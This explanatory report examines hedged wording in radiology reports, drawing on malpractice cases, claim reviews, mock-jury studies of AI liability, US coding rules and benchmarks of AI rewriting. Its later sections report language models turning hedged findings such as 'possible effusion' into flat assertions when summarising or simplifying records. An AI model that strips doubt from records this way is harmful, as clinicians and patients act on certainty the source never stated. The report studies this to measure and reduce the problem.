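The largest payment, $1.5 million, followed a screening mammogram of a 57-year-old woman. The radiologist described a dense area in the right breast with benign-looking calcifications, and added, "Clinical correlation and follow-up studies are recommended to exclude a mass." The radiologist did not specify which studies to do or when. Eight months later the woman found a lump, which was an invasive cancer.

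In a third case, the same patient received firm advice and then conditional advice. A 37-year-old man's chest X-ray showed a possible nodule, and the radiologist recommended another X-ray in three to four months, which the man had on time. The radiologist then suspected overlapping blood vessels and wrote that a CT "may be of value" to exclude a nodule. Nobody did the CT, and a year later the man had a large lung tumour. The case settled for an undisclosed amount. One patient proves little, especially as the unchanged second X-ray was itself reassuring, but the pattern matches the lower follow-up rates after conditional advice.

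One of the seven radiologists Berlin discusses recommended a further test, and the case still settled for $1.25 million. The radiologist had described an irregular oesophagus "compatible with peptic esophagitis" (inflammation from stomach acid) and recommended another look after treatment, by endoscopy or X-ray. The patient stayed away for 14 months and turned out to have cancer. Berlin's statement that none of the seven clearly recommended a further study is therefore too strong.

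Berlin's stronger point is that none of the reports mentioned cancer, even as a possibility. Berlin's examples of what the radiologists should have written include "carcinoma is possible", which is a hedge. Another of the seven reports contained no hedge. It described an "irregularity in the cardia of the stomach" (the part next to the oesophagus) and a small hernia, without any interpretation, and the case settled for $900,000. The seven cases are therefore a better argument for naming the serious possibility than for sounding certain.

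### A disease with no name

NORCAL Group, a malpractice insurer, describes a case in which the wording of a CT report was in dispute. A 52-year-old woman came to an emergency department with back pain so severe that she could not stand or walk. In a preliminary report, the radiologist focused on worn discs and joints in her spine, and wrote that "a pathologic process cannot be excluded" but also that there was no obvious acute abnormality. The emergency physician blamed arthritis and sent her home. The next day another hospital found an abscess pressing on her spinal cord. Despite immediate surgery, she never regained the use of her lower body.

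She sued the first hospital, the emergency physician and the radiologist, who all blamed one another. The radiologist argued that the scan request left out her pain and inability to walk, which would have made infection a more obvious suspicion. This is plausible, given how often radiologists hedge when they lack the patient's history. The expert witnesses disagreed about whether the wording was acceptable. Some thought the radiologist should have written "infection" or described bone destruction, and should have said where in the spine the problem was. The experts also disagreed about whether the radiologist had a duty to recommend an MRI, which detects spinal infections much better than CT.

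"A pathologic process" means little more than "some disease", so the hedge gave the emergency physician nothing to look for. It did not prevent the lawsuit, but it may have helped the radiologist a little. Some experts were willing to defend the report, and a firm "no infection" would probably have been harder to defend. NORCAL Group does not state how the case ended.

### How much these cases can prove

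NORCAL Group and Berlin chose their cases to teach radiologists to write clearly. Berlin's are unusual because all seven ended in a settlement. *Diagnostic errors drive 83% of this specialty’s malpractice claims*, from Becker's ASC Review, covers 1,165 US lawsuits from 2008 to 2018, of which 44.5% ended in a settlement, 27.2% in a verdict for the radiologist and 14.5% in dismissal. Seven cases drawn at random from a pool like that would all be settlements about 0.3% of the time.

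A settlement also doesn't show that the wording caused the delay. The referring doctors in Berlin's cases testified, or told their lawyers, that they would have acted much sooner on a stronger report. But they had an interest in saying so, because the alternative explanation was their own carelessness. Berlin accepts that carelessness may explain some of the delays.

A bigger problem is that a lawsuit prevented by a hedge leaves no record. Suppose radiologists miss 200 cancers, half in vague reports and half in firmly normal ones. Twenty patients with firm reports sue, but only ten with vague reports do, because lawyers think cases over vague reports are weaker. The vague wording has halved the risk of a lawsuit, but someone who collects lawsuits over vague reports will find only the ten it failed to prevent.

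Experts are mostly sceptical of hedging as a legal defence. McCoubrie says there is evidence that it does not protect radiologists from liability. *Hiding in the Hedges* (Mezrich, 2019) discusses hedging as one of several habits that affect the risk of a lawsuit, along with apologies and the pace of work. Mezrich, who has degrees in medicine and law, sees the report as the radiologist's chance to record at the time what they saw and thought, according to Radiology Business' *A radiologist’s guide to minimizing the risk of medical malpractice claims*. A vague report wastes that chance, because a jury can't tell from "cannot exclude" whether the radiologist seriously considered the disease. Mezrich's reasoning is sensible, but it is legal advice and does not measure how hedged reports fare in court.

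### What 220 claims add

Benjamin Strong, chief medical officer of vRad, has seen far more cases than most radiologists. The company's radiologists interpret scans remotely, mainly for emergency departments. His April lecture *137 Years of Malpractice* (Strong, 2026) reviews 220 claims that closed over 41 months. Courts threw out 36 of them, another 136 closed without a payment, and 48 led to a payment. Strong left out three of the paid claims because they concerned procedures. In 35 of the remaining 45, the radiologist had misread the scan.

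Some of those reports hedged heavily. In one case, a man with pain in his side had a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. The radiologist missed the tear, wrote at length about a kidney and then added an equally long addendum. The man died about 36 hours later, and vRad paid $850,000. When the company's medical directors graded the report, they marked it down for hedging. The hedging was about the kidney, so it could hardly have protected a radiologist who had missed the tear. Another report, which missed a blocked artery to the bowel, was full of disclaimers and ended with "et cetera". That case cost the company $200,000.

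Strong also discusses a case in which the disclaimer did relate to the error. A patient who had once had stomach surgery for weight loss came in with severe abdominal pain and had a CT without contrast dye. The radiologist warned that masses can be missed on such scans, but also missed the bowel twisting around its blood supply. The patient lost much of the bowel, and the payment was $1.3 million. Strong calls standard disclaimers "worthless" in court, but thinks it would have helped the defence if the radiologist had specifically advised repeating the scan with contrast and the referrer had not done so. Mezrich, quoted in Health Imaging's *5 tips to minimize malpractice risks in radiology*, similarly says that appropriate recommendations can protect radiologists by "putting the onus back on the referring clinician".

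If they are right, the law rewards recommending tests more than it rewards vague wording. That could help patients when the test is useful. But a radiologist who wants to shift responsibility has a reason to recommend a scan whether or not it would change the treatment, and the referrer then has a reason to order it. A count of hedging words wouldn't detect this defensiveness, because "repeat CT with contrast is recommended" is clear.

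Strong has extensive experience, but the lecture covers the wording of only a few reports, all from cases that ended in payment. A comparison with the 136 unpaid claims would be more convincing. If hedged reports were much more common among the unpaid claims, hedging might have helped after all. That comparison would still leave out cases in which patients never filed a claim. To include those, researchers would have to start from a sample of missed diseases and see which ones led to a claim.

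### Vague wording as a share of all claims

In larger reviews, lawyers and insurers rarely treat communication as the main problem. *The role of radiology in diagnostic error* (Siegal, Stratchko and DeRoo, 2017) examined 1,325 cases in which reviewers at an insurer's database considered radiology primarily responsible. The most recent figures come from a study led by Divya Kumari of 399,568 malpractice payments across all specialties, reported in AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. Diagnostic errors accounted for 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties.

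| Source | Cases | Diagnostic error | Communication failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuntMinnie, on Baker's review | 3,231 claims, up to 2004 | 54% | 2% |
| Siegal and colleagues | 1,325 cases, 2010–2014 | 58% | 23% |
| Becker's ASC Review | 1,165 lawsuits, 2008–2018 | 82.9% | 5.9% |
| Strong | 45 paid claims | 78% | 11% |
| AuntMinnie, on Kumari's study | radiology payments, 1990–2024 | 71.3% | not given |

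The 23% figure is much higher than the others partly because Siegal and colleagues could record several factors for one case, so a misread scan and a late phone call could both count. They also included failures to tell the patient. Neither of their examples of communication failure involves a vague phrase. One is an urgent correction that nobody phoned through, and the other is an abnormal result that the radiologist had not flagged in the record.

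The table has no category for vague wording, so it can't show how many lawsuits vague wording causes. The number could be higher than the communication column suggests. All of Berlin's patients alleged a delayed diagnosis, and a reviewer might well have filed their cases under diagnostic error. Still, most claims in these reviews are about the diagnosis, so a radiologist would probably avoid more lawsuits by missing fewer diseases than by changing a few phrases.

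Baker was struck that only 21 of the 3,231 claims alleged that the radiologist had failed to do an additional test. He suggested that fear of such claims might lead doctors to order unnecessary tests. The fear does look exaggerated, but the figure is hard to interpret because a patient whose cancer would have shown up on a second scan will probably sue over the missed cancer rather than the missing scan.

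### Lawsuits over too much certainty

Unnecessary scans rarely lead to lawsuits, but unnecessary surgery can. *When radiologists get it wrong* (Hendry, 2026) describes a young Canadian woman whose MRI showed a brain abnormality. The radiologist reported that it was most consistent with a glioma, a type of brain tumour, and recommended surgery. Surgeons opened her skull and took a sample, which contained no cancer. Complications left her with permanent neurological damage, and her claim ended in mediation.

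The woman's expert said some features of the scan pointed to demyelination, damage to the insulation around nerve fibres that does not require this surgery. The report had hardly discussed those features. Mahsa Dabirian, a lawyer at the firm that represented the woman, says the law does not require radiologists to be certain, but does require them to list the reasonable possibilities and avoid certainty that the images don't support. The firm helped produce the article, so this is the plaintiff's account of the case.

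Here, a hedge might have protected both the patient and the radiologist. "Probably a glioma, but demyelination is possible, and a repeat MRI could help to distinguish them" would have given the surgeon a reason to wait. If the expert was right about the scan, the doubt would also have been justified. Although this radiologist left out the less dangerous diagnosis rather than the dangerous one, as in Berlin's cases, the accusation is much the same, that the referrer never learned of a possibility that should have changed the decision.

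### Mock juries

Few malpractice cases reach a jury. Strong also looked at the histories of more than 800 radiologists who had worked for vRad over about a decade. About half had faced a claim at some point in their careers, but only 26 cases had gone to trial, and the patient had won one. Juries still influence settlements, because lawyers negotiate by estimating what a jury would do. Strong says they usually multiply the likely award by the chance of losing and by the radiologist's share of the blame. In the case of the man with the torn aorta, the lawyers expected an award of $5–7 million, a 40% chance of losing and a 25% share of the blame. That comes to $500,000–700,000, less than the $850,000 vRad paid.

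Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues have tested how AI affects judgments of liability. For their first experiment, published in 2025, they recruited 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found what the radiologist missed, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

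Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, error rate given | about a third |
| AI found the bleed | nearly three quarters |

The gap between the first two rows could easily be chance with groups of this size. The increase when the AI had found the bleed is much larger. The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Participants may have been more forgiving of the radiologist once they knew that the AI sometimes missed bleeds too. Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as magic, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it when they learn that it makes mistakes.

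The second experiment used the same kind of brain scan and varied how the radiologist worked. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, all 282 participants read about an AI system that had correctly flagged the scan. The radiologist nevertheless reported no evidence of bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleed worse and caused permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result already visible, and in the other, first without the AI and then again with it.

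The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions, but 106 of the 142 participants (74.7%) who read about the single reading thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read about the double reading. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), which covers the published version in *Nature Health*, notes that the double-reading result was close to the earlier result for a radiologist who used no AI. By the calculation Strong describes, a rise in the chance of losing from 53% to 75% would increase a settlement by about 40% if nothing else changed.

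Real verdicts could differ from these percentages because participants read a short summary online and decided alone, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. In the second experiment, they decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A real jury would also have to consider whether the mistake caused the injury and how much the patient should receive.

Neither experiment varied how firmly the radiologist wrote. In the second, the report always said there was no evidence of a bleed. The results suggest that jurors respond to signs of careful thought, so a radiologist who explained a doubt might do better than one who dismissed it. But a hedge could also count against the radiologist. If the report had read "a small bleed cannot be excluded", jurors might have asked why a radiologist who suspected a bleed did not telephone before the patient received the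 drug. They might equally have blamed the doctor who gave the drug despite the warning. Bernstein's team could test this by adding the wording to the same story, with and without a recommendation to repeat the scan.

The results may be more relevant to hedges written by AI. A system that marks every scan as a "possible bleed" creates a warning that the radiologist has to override each time. If one of those patients later turns out to have a bleed, the AI will appear to have found it. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) notes that some hospitals keep permanent records of AI findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer may be able to find the warning years later. Radiologists might then repeat the AI's hedges in their own reports to be safe. Disclosing how often such warnings are wrong might reduce the pressure to do so, though these experiments didn't test vague warnings.

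An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* found that, to a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, doctors who accepted an AI system's advice seemed less liable than those who rejected it, even when the advice departed from standard care. A doctor who knows this has a reason to leave an AI summary unchanged, even if its wording is too vague or too firm.

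### Who answers for an AI-written summary

Suppose a radiologist writes "possible pulmonary embolism", an AI summary changes it to "pulmonary embolism", and a doctor prescribes blood thinners that cause a serious bleed. The patient could try to sue the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the software. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reported in March 2026 that questions about liability for AI in radiology remained largely unanswered, so courts may have to adapt rules they developed for other mistakes.

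The doctor is the most obvious person to sue. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* (2025), a review of European rules and Romanian practice, states that a radiologist is liable only if the patient shows harm, a clear causal link and fault. US negligence law has much the same requirements. For the summary, fault would depend on whether a reasonable doctor would have opened the original report before prescribing. The causal link could also be hard to prove, since many doctors would start treatment for a suspected embolism anyway.

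Blaming the software is unlikely to protect a doctor in court. Berlin cites a 1992 Ohio case, *Reed v. Weber*, for the principle that radiologists are responsible for their own lapses whether or not another doctor was also negligent. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a doctor who relied on a faulty summary. Calling the text a draft may not help either. Strong warns radiologists not to rely on a report's "preliminary" status as a defence. He estimates that when one radiologist misses something in a preliminary reading, the next misses it too about half the time, and he worries that AI drafts will lead to the same complacency.

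A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own decisions, such as which software to use and whether a clinician must check each summary. It can also monitor how often hedges disappear from the summaries. A hospital that sent AI rewrites directly to patients would have a particularly weak excuse for an error, because no clinician would have had the chance to notice it.

A patient suing the developer would probably claim that the product was defective. US courts have not always agreed on whether software counts as a product. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 explicitly includes software, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on negligence claims involving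 AI in 2025, so national law still mostly governs those claims.

Radiologists are divided over who should be legally responsible for a bad outcome involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. A court need not follow these opinions.

### Whether a disclaimer helps

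Many AI products carry a line such as "AI-generated content may contain errors. Verify before use." This is much like the standard disclaimers that Strong considers worthless, because it applies to every summary and gives the doctor no indication of what to check. It may even harm the doctor's defence, since a patient's lawyer could point out that the doctor did not check the original despite the on-screen advice to do so.

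The developer might benefit more. Under the US learned intermediary rule, the maker of a drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A developer could argue that a warning on a summary does the same. That argument would be harder to make for a patient-friendly rewrite that no doctor had seen. Under the European Union's 2024 directive, a company cannot use a contract term to exclude its liability to an injured person, so small print alone would not protect the developer.

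A specific warning is more useful to everyone. "This summary does not include the CT from 3 March" gives the doctor something to do, as does "The radiologist wrote 'possible embolism'; see the full report." Such a warning might also help the developer or hospital show that the doctor had the information needed to avoid the mistake, by analogy with Strong's advice on recommendations. But nobody can attach a specific warning to an error the system has not detected.

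### Billing rules that penalise "probable"

In the United States, a doctor's wording also affects which diagnosis goes on the bill. The federal government's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* set different rules for outpatients and inpatients. For an outpatient visit, coders may not report a diagnosis described as "probable", "suspected", "questionable", "compatible with" or "consistent with", or in similar terms. They must instead code what the doctor has established, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result. If the note reads "probable pneumonia", the coder may have to report a cough and a fever.

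The rule for hospital inpatients is almost the reverse. If the diagnosis is still "probable", "possible" or "suspected" at discharge, the guidelines tell coders to "code the condition as if it existed". A few conditions, including HIV and COVID-19, are exceptions and need a confirmed diagnosis. The reasoning is that the tests and treatment for a suspected disease often resemble those for a confirmed one, so the hospital has done much of the same work.

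These rules can affect payment. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays a fixed amount for most hospital stays, based partly on the diagnoses, so a hospital can be paid for "probable" pneumonia as if the patient definitely had it. Outpatient payments depend mostly on the services provided, but insurers also look at the diagnosis when they decide whether a test was necessary. Some private Medicare plans receive more money for members with certain diagnoses, so they have a further reason to want definite diagnoses in outpatient records.

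Fear of a lawsuit may encourage a doctor to add "probable" to a diagnosis, but outpatient billing rules reward leaving it out. The rules don't permit a doctor to state a diagnosis more firmly than the evidence supports, and a doctor who is unsure can document the symptoms instead. The risk of an overstated diagnosis is greater if a company designs an ambient scribe to produce notes that are easy to bill. Such a scribe could prompt the doctor for a definite diagnosis whenever the conversation contained only a probable one, and clinicians would have to catch the overstatement, as they sometimes do when they soften a draft. A safer prompt would ask whether the diagnosis is confirmed and accept "no" as an answer.

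The rules also conflict with how radiologists use some phrases. Many write "consistent with" when they are nearly certain, but coders must treat it as an uncertain diagnosis. A radiologist who writes "consistent with pneumonia" for an outpatient may think the diagnosis is settled, while the bill lists only symptoms. Changing the phrase to "pneumonia" would fix the bill, but it would overstate the radiologist's certainty if they meant 90%.

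For inpatients, coding removes the hedge. A doctor may write "probable pneumonia" in the discharge note, but the coded record will show pneumonia. If an AI system later builds a summary from the codes, it could list the disease as an established part of the patient's history even if it copies the codes accurately. The system would need to check the discharge note to find that the diagnosis was uncertain.

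## Tests of how AI rewriting changes doubt already in the record

Hospital coders remove "probable" from an inpatient's diagnosis because a rule requires it. Language models often remove it without being asked when they summarise or rewrite a record. To measure how often this happens, Du and colleagues assembled 1,200 documents, 200 of each of six kinds: the assessment, hospital course and discharge diagnosis from discharge summaries, the findings and impression from radiology reports, and whole pathology reports.

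Software searched the documents for about 90 phrases that signal how sure the writer was, and linked each phrase to the finding it described. This produced 9,184 pairs, such as "possible" with "pneumonia", at five levels:

- certain absence, such as "no evidence of" (3,233 pairs)
- probable, such as "likely" or "consistent with" (2,147)
- possible, such as "may represent" or "cannot exclude" (2,631)
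- indeterminate, such as "unclear" or "equivocal" (467)
- something to check, with no claim either way, such as "rule out" or a question mark (706)

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, none of them the strongest model of its time, then rewrote the documents both as short handoff summaries for the next clinician and as plain-language versions for the patient. Each model did both tasks with a plain prompt and again with a guarded prompt, which included an instruction not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

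For each pair, the software first checked whether the finding appeared in the new text. Among the findings that did, the researchers counted how many kept the same level of doubt and how many lost all sign of it. They also counted smaller shifts towards certainty and shifts away from it. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the plain prompt and the second is for the guarded one. The last two columns are shares of the findings that appeared in the new text.

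| Model and task | Findings kept | Same level of doubt | Flat assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, handoff summary | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, handoff summary | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
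| gpt-oss-120b, handoff summary | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |

With the plain prompt, no model kept the original level of doubt for even half of the findings it retained. Only about 2% gained doubt, and 4–6% moved part of the way towards certainty. (These categories still leave out 7–16% of the retained findings, and the paper does not explain what happened to them.)

The losses are larger when we count all the findings in the source. Out of every 100, Claude Haiku's patient versions kept 33 with the plain prompt, and only 11 of those had the original level of doubt. The same model's guarded handoff summaries did best, keeping 68 findings, 42 of them with the original level of doubt.

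A missing finding is not always a mistake, since the handoff prompt asked for a concise summary. The software may also have missed some findings that were present. If a patient version said "fluid around the lungs" instead of "pleural effusion", the software had to match the two phrases, and its medical dictionary may not have covered every everyday description.

BERTScore, a common measure of how close two texts are in meaning, was between 82% and 86% for every set of rewrites. A developer who relied on it would hardly notice that the doubt had gone.

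### What the counting rules leave unclear

More than a third of the pairs were plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", which contain no doubt to lose. Du and colleagues did not report separately how often these kept their original level, and the rate for real hedges depends heavily on that. Gemini's plain handoff summaries kept the original level for 46% of retained findings. If 35% of those findings were negatives, as in the source, the rate for real hedges could range from 16%, if every negative kept its level, to about 70%, if none did.

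Neither extreme is likely, but which one is closer depends on how the software classified the rewritten text. The paper explains how the software located each finding in that text, but not how it classified the doubt attached to the finding. If it used the same phrase lists, it would have missed many ordinary ways of expressing absence or possibility. The list for absence includes "no" and "negative for" but not "did not show", and the list for possibility includes "may represent" but not "may have". "Your scan did not show pneumonia" and "you may have pneumonia" could then both count as definite statements that the patient has pneumonia.

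This problem would affect patient versions most, because they are supposed to use everyday language, and it might partly explain their worse scores. Summaries for clinicians probably keep the word "no" more often, so for them the low estimate of how many hedges survived is easier to believe.

The five levels also miss some changes that would matter to a referrer. The full phrase lists place both "suspicious for" and "cannot exclude" at the "possible" level, so swapping one for the other would count as preserving doubt. But the Philadelphia radiologists put "suspicious for" at about 75% and "cannot exclude" at no more than about 25%.

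The benchmark also has no level for findings that are definitely present. If a pathologist wrote "carcinoma" and a model changed it to "possible carcinoma", the benchmark would not register the change. The 2% figure for added doubt is therefore probably too low.

The pairs also contain errors. Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct on average. Random errors would add noise to all the results, but they don't explain why the changes went so heavily in one direction.

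### Rewriting one sentence at a time

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured changes in certainty without relying on phrase matching. They took 800 sentences from the findings sections of chest X-ray reports, half hedged and half firm, and had five small or mid-sized models rewrite each one. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its rewrite and judged which sounded more certain, using a five-point scale with "no clear difference" as the midpoint.

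The researchers did not tell the judge which text was the original. The judge compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and if it rated a different text as more certain each time, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. Their measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites that the judge rated more or less certain than the original.

Distortion ranged from 24% to 38% when the task was to paraphrase the sentence, and from 13% to 27% when the task was to simplify it for a patient. Four of the five models made sentences more certain 1.5 to 3 times as often as they made them less certain. The fifth, Llama 3.3, weakened more sentences than it strengthened.

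Belem and colleagues checked the judge against 129 people, who compared 240 pairs of texts. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical person, so the judge seems to be at least as good a guide as one reader. But the readers agreed poorly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, so many of the differences must have been slight or debatable.

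All 240 pairs came from scientific findings, not radiology, and the participants were American adults with degrees rather than doctors. Patients and radiologists interpret some hedges very differently, so approval from lay readers of science is limited evidence that the judge can assess a radiology report.

A few of the judge's published ratings of radiology sentences look doubtful. One original said that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the rewrite said it was "difficult to determine whether or not" there was any. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, although it sounds, if anything, less certain. Other ratings look right, such as the one for a rewrite that changed "concerning for pneumonia" to "a strong likelihood of pneumonia". The researchers picked these examples because the judge disagreed with an older classifier, so errors are probably more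 common among them than in the judge's ratings overall.

That classifier, which rates each text separately, detected much less distortion in the same radiology sentences, at 6–13% for paraphrasing and 3–6% for simplifying. We can't say with any confidence how often these models change a sentence's certainty, but by both measures, when they do change it, they usually increase it.

### Five rewrites in a row

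A finding may pass from a radiology report to a handoff summary, then a discharge letter and finally a version for the patient. To imitate such a chain, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own output four more times. They compared each version with the original sentence.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of sentences made more certain rose by 13–20 percentage points between the first and fifth rewrites, while the share made less certain hardly changed.

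One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions". The wording changed to "may be present" in a later version and "are present" in another. Someone comparing only the first two versions would probably see nothing wrong. A hospital that checks each document against the one before it could therefore miss the problem, and checking against the original report would be safer.

The test may exaggerate or understate what happens in a real chain. The models had to reword the text each time, whereas a discharge letter might copy a sentence unchanged. But a real chain also includes summarising, and clinicians may edit the text between steps.

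### Does plain language lose more doubt?

The two studies compare plain language with different things, so both could be right even though they appear to disagree about rewriting for patients. In the first, patient versions preserved doubt less well than handoff summaries. In the second, simplified sentences were less distorted than paraphrased ones for every model except Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Simplifying can leave "may" in place because it is already a plain word, but paraphrasing encourages replacing it.

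The prompts may matter as much as the tasks. Belem and colleagues told the models that simplified the sentences to preserve all clinical information and not to add interpretations, which is close to a guarded prompt. They gave the models that paraphrased little more than an instruction to produce one sentence. This difference could account for much of the simplifying models' advantage.

The difference in the overall rates also has several likely causes. One is that every pair in the first benchmark contained a phrase about certainty, while half of the sentences in the second were already firm. Most models made 25–30% of the least certain sentences more certain, which is closer to the 38–45% rate of flat assertions that Du and colleagues found.

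Du and colleagues also set the models' "temperature" to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word every time. Belem and colleagues mostly used a more random setting. When they tried zero on scientific text, distortion rose by 9–20%, mainly through added certainty. If the same is true of medical text, a setting that developers may choose for consistency could remove more of the doubt in the record.

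The first benchmark also used longer documents, averaging 572 words, while the second study mostly used single sentences. A model that condenses a long document has to leave things out, and a hedge is easy to cut. But when Belem and colleagues had models rewrite the whole findings section of 800 X-ray reports, only 2–5% of the sentences changed in certainty.

The 2–5% figure is a share of all sentences, and most sentences in a findings section are plain statements such as "the lungs are clear". The rate among hedged sentences could therefore be much higher. The researchers chose reports with at least one hedged sentence, and the reports behind their single-sentence test had about six sentences each. If the longer reports were similar, and each had one hedged sentence that accounted for all the changes, then 2–5% of all sentences would be roughly 13–32% of the hedged ones, about the same as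 in the single-sentence test. This estimate is rough, and nobody has compared the whole-report judge with human readers, but it suggests that the two results are compatible.

### Stronger models

Both studies relied mainly on small models, so Belem and colleagues repeated the paraphrasing of radiology sentences with larger ones.

| Model | Certainty changed | Became more certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.8% | 20.8% |
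| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 is far more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, but it changed the certainty of almost as many sentences. GPT-5.4 mini did best, but it was also the judge and might have favoured its own writing. Favouritism is probably not the whole explanation, because the older classifier also found less distortion from GPT-5.4 mini than from GPT-5.4 nano.

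These results suggest that the problem is not mainly a lack of ability. In a separate test, Du and colleagues gave 500 short extracts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to identify the level of doubt in each. It was right 78% of the time, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been due to mistakes in the answer key. It did best on plain negatives and worst on "possible". A model that can usually recognise a hedge when asked may still drop it to keep its writing short and fluent.

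A more recent test found more favorable results for the models. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), published in November, evaluates summaries of reports that the researchers had altered by either substituting terms or removing the impression section. With substituted terms, GPT-5 mini scored about 0.85 out of 1 both for keeping the facts and for keeping their certainty. Without the impression, it scored about 0.95 for the facts and 0.90 for certainty. Asking for a detailed rather than a concise summary made almost no difference.

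These scores are much higher than the 34–46% in the first benchmark, but they are not directly comparable. An average score can be high because most statements in a report are easy to preserve, even if the model mishandles the few that are in doubt. The gap without the impression may also reflect a different failure from losing someone else's hedge, because a model that has to interpret the findings alone may state its own conclusion too firmly.

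All the models in these tests are older than the best ones available in December 2026. Newer models may do better, but model size had a weak effect on the results, which is a reason to test them on this task rather than assume an improvement.

### Telling a model to preserve doubt

The guarded prompt used by Du and colleagues raised the share of findings with the right level of doubt by 7–19 percentage points, with the largest gain in handoff summaries. But the share reached only 63% at best, and the other retained findings had the wrong level of doubt or were in no category.

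We can't attribute the whole gain to the instruction about hedges, because the same prompt also told the models to use only information in the source and to preserve its level of detail. The handoff summaries also kept more findings with this prompt, so the models may have preserved more hedges partly because they copied more of the text.

For scientific text only, Belem and colleagues added their instructions one at a time, telling the models first to preserve the meaning, then not to invent anything, and finally to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrasing and from 64.3% to 41.9% for rewriting as news. The instruction about certainty balanced the remaining errors, with about as many texts weakened as strengthened.

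Summaries that overstate confidence as often as they understate it look better on average than summaries with a consistent bias, but that balance does not help an individual patient. If one summary turns a 30% chance of a clot into a definite diagnosis and another turns a definite clot into a possibility, the average confidence may be about right, but a doctor could treat both patients wrongly.

A second check after the rewriting might work better than a longer prompt. Software could list the hedged findings in the source, find each one in the new text and ask a model whether the doubt is the same. Both teams suggest a similar check, but neither has tested one. Gemini's 78% in the recognition test is somewhat encouraging, though at that level the check would still miss some errors and raise false alarms.

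The simplest safeguard in summaries for clinicians may be to quote the radiologist's hedge word for word. This would not work for patients, who often misread phrases such as "consistent with", so a test that rewarded exact copying would give lower scores to patient summaries that explained the hedge more clearly.

### What clinicians change in scribe drafts

The best evidence from real clinics on doubt in AI text comes from ambient scribes. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared drafts from two commercial scribes with the notes that clinicians at University of California Health signed. The 62,811 pairs of note sections covered primary care and 32 other specialties.

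The researchers matched similar sentences in the draft and the final note, and looked at the words that clinicians had replaced. They counted hedges with a list of 536 terms. In 4,803 sections, the replaced text had no hedge before editing and at least one afterwards. In 3,135 sections, the opposite happened. In 84% of sections, the replaced text had no hedge before or after editing.

This suggests that scribes write more firmly than clinicians want, but the clinicians' replacements were also longer. Based on the published averages, the text they removed had about 2.9 hedges per 100 words, and their replacements had about 3.0. Much of the apparent increase in hedging could therefore come from clinicians writing more.

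The list makes this worse because it includes "or" and "if". Changing "or" to "if" was the second most common swap, and it often has nothing to do with how sure the clinician is. Zhou and colleagues also scored how each edit changed the text's certainty, and found that 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. But 386 of the listed terms count towards doubt and only 46 towards certainty, so extra words would tend to push this score towards doubt too.

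The individual word swaps are more convincing. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, more than any other swap, and "likely" to "possible" another 20 times. The reverse changes were not among the ten most common swaps, so each happened at most 19 times. Changing "likely" to "possibly" or "possible" did lower the stated probability, probably from around 75% to 50% if the clinicians understood the words as most radiologists do. But these edits are very few among more than 60,000 sections.

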